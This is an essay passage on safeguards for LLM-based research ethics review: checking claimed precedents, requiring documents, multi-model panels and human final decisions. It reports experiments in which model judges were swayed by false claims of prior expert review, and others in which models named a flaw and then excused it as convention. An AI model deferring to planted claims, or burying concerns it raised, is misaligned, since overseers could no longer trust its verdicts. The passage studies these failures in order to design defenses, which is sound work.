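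The changes are small, and leaving out the failures makes them look larger. The models are also old. But the persuasive sentences were part of the solutions the models graded, much as a claim of precedent would be part of a protocol. Warning the models about persuasion reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

A board can check an investigator's claim about its past decisions. A search tool would look for the earlier protocol, the verdict, the conditions and the board's reasons, and give these to the reviewer in place of the claim. If it found nothing, staff would remove the claim and ask the investigator for details. *Development of Application-Specific Large Language Models to Facilitate Research Ethics Review* proposes tools that could do much of this, including retrieval and consistency checks, and calls for pilot studies. Checking precedents this way is still only a proposal.

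If the tool searches for earlier protocols using the investigator's wording, such as "brief analgesic deferral", it will tend to find ones that used the same phrase, and these may have been approved partly because of it. The tool should instead search by procedure, participants and risk, using the neutral summary if there is one. It should also return refusals and demands for changes, because an investigator has no reason to mention those.

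Real precedents can mislead too. Ebadian and colleagues found that models sometimes preferred a flawed experiment because it followed common practice, an error they call "convention as validity". A model that sees three genuine approvals may not check whether the boards were right. To reduce this risk, the reviewer could give a provisional verdict before it sees any precedents, then explain any change. The approach also depends on good records, which many boards lack, and the reviewer can't check approvals from other universities unless they share their records.

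### Requiring documents

An AI ethics reviewer could mark each factual claim as unconfirmed until it has a supporting document. An investigator who says that participants have consented can send the consent form, and one who says that three universities approved the study can send their approval letters. Amugongo and colleagues' system already checks consent forms themselves to see whether they permit further use of data, but a general rule that AI ethics reviewers need documents for factual claims is only a proposal.

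The closest test had less encouraging results. Brown and colleagues tried four ways to stop Claude Sonnet 4.6 from being swayed by a false report that an expert had already checked an AI agent's work. One was a checklist that made Sonnet cite specific evidence for every requirement. Another was the instruction, mentioned earlier, to distrust prior reviews and reach its own conclusion. The last column of the table is calculated by assuming that a judge starts with 75 correct verdicts out of 100 and that a note then contradicts all 100.

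| Safeguard | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 69 |
| Instruction to distrust prior reviews | 5% | 12% | 74 |
| Checklist that requires cited evidence | 16% | 19% | 68 |
| Guidance drawn from the judge's past work | 8% | 13% | 72 |
| Second check of failing verdicts | 16% | 29% | 70 |

The checklist prevented few mistakes and lost more than a third of the corrections, so on this calculation it did slightly worse than no safeguard. Requiring evidence evidently isn't enough when the judge has the evidence but still defers to the expert. This requirement might help more in ethics review, where the problem is often that nobody has sent the evidence.

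The instruction to distrust prior reviews did best, but it also suppressed the most corrections. It lowered the rate of overturned correct verdicts by 13 percentage points and the rate of corrections by 18. It therefore improves accuracy if the judge is right in more than 58% (18 / 31) of the cases where a claim contradicts it, and reduces accuracy if the judge is right less often. It would probably work less well against a kind of false claim that nobody had anticipated.

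In ethics review, losing these corrections would mainly harm good studies. Investigators almost always argue for approval, so their claims can correct the reviewer only when it has wrongly objected to something. If an anaesthetist truthfully explained that a standard technique is harmless, the model might no longer respond to her explanation. Requiring documents would at least give her a way to correct it.

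The board can limit the extra work for honest investigators by asking for documents only when its verdict would change if a claim were false.

### Several reviewers

Using several models helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose a claimed precedent has a 20% chance of persuading each of three models to approve a bad study. If their errors are independent, a majority will approve it about 10% of the time. If the three are copies of one model, like the panel Thorne and colleagues tested, and a precedent that persuades one persuades them all, the chance is still 20%.

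A board could instead send a study to a human whenever any model objects. If the models' errors are independent, the chance that all three would approve the bad study falls to 0.8%. But if each model wrongly flags 15% of sound studies, about 39% of sound studies will draw at least one objection and go to a human.

Discussion between models may help with some tasks. In *Discuss More, Comment Less* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), copies of one model took on six roles and reviewed AI-written papers separately, then discussed their comments and voted on them. The papers improved more after this review than after simpler ones, but the experiment didn't test whether the panel resisted persuasion.

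Two of the panel's rules would be dangerous in ethics review. The panel discards any comment that at least three of the other five reviewers oppose, which could silence the only reviewer to notice a serious risk. Such a rule might have discarded Huston's lone objection to the study her board was about to approve. The panel also can't count a limitation as a weakness if the authors admit it. An investigator could protect a four-hour delay in pain relief from criticism by listing it under "limitations".

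### A human decision

The most widely recommended safeguard is to have a person make the final decision, but searches up to October 2026 found no experiment measuring whether board members notice when framing has swayed a model's review. How well this safeguard works probably depends on what the person reads and when.

A board member who reads the protocol and writes down a provisional verdict before opening the model's report can use the report to find things she missed. If she reads the report first, she may look only for the problems it mentions. Reading the protocol first saves less time, though, and saving time is the main reason to use the model. A board might have members read the protocol and record a verdict first for every study above minimal risk, and let them start with the report for the rest.

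The person should also see every serious concern the model raised, including those it dismissed. Ebadian and colleagues found that models that chose the flawed experiment had often named the flaw, then excused it as standard practice or accepted the proposal's justification. If the report contains only the verdict "approve", the person won't see these concerns. If it also records that adolescents will wait four hours for pain relief, a board member can reject the study even though the model assumed that three universities had good reasons for it.

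Studies that the model clears without concerns need a different check, because nothing in the report would make anyone look again. The board could give a random sample of them a full human review. Suppose a model clears 200 studies a year and is wrong about ten. If the board reviews 20 of the 200 at random, it has about a two in three chance of finding at least one mistake. It would probably miss most of the others, but finding one would be a reason to recheck the rest and find out what the model had overlooked.
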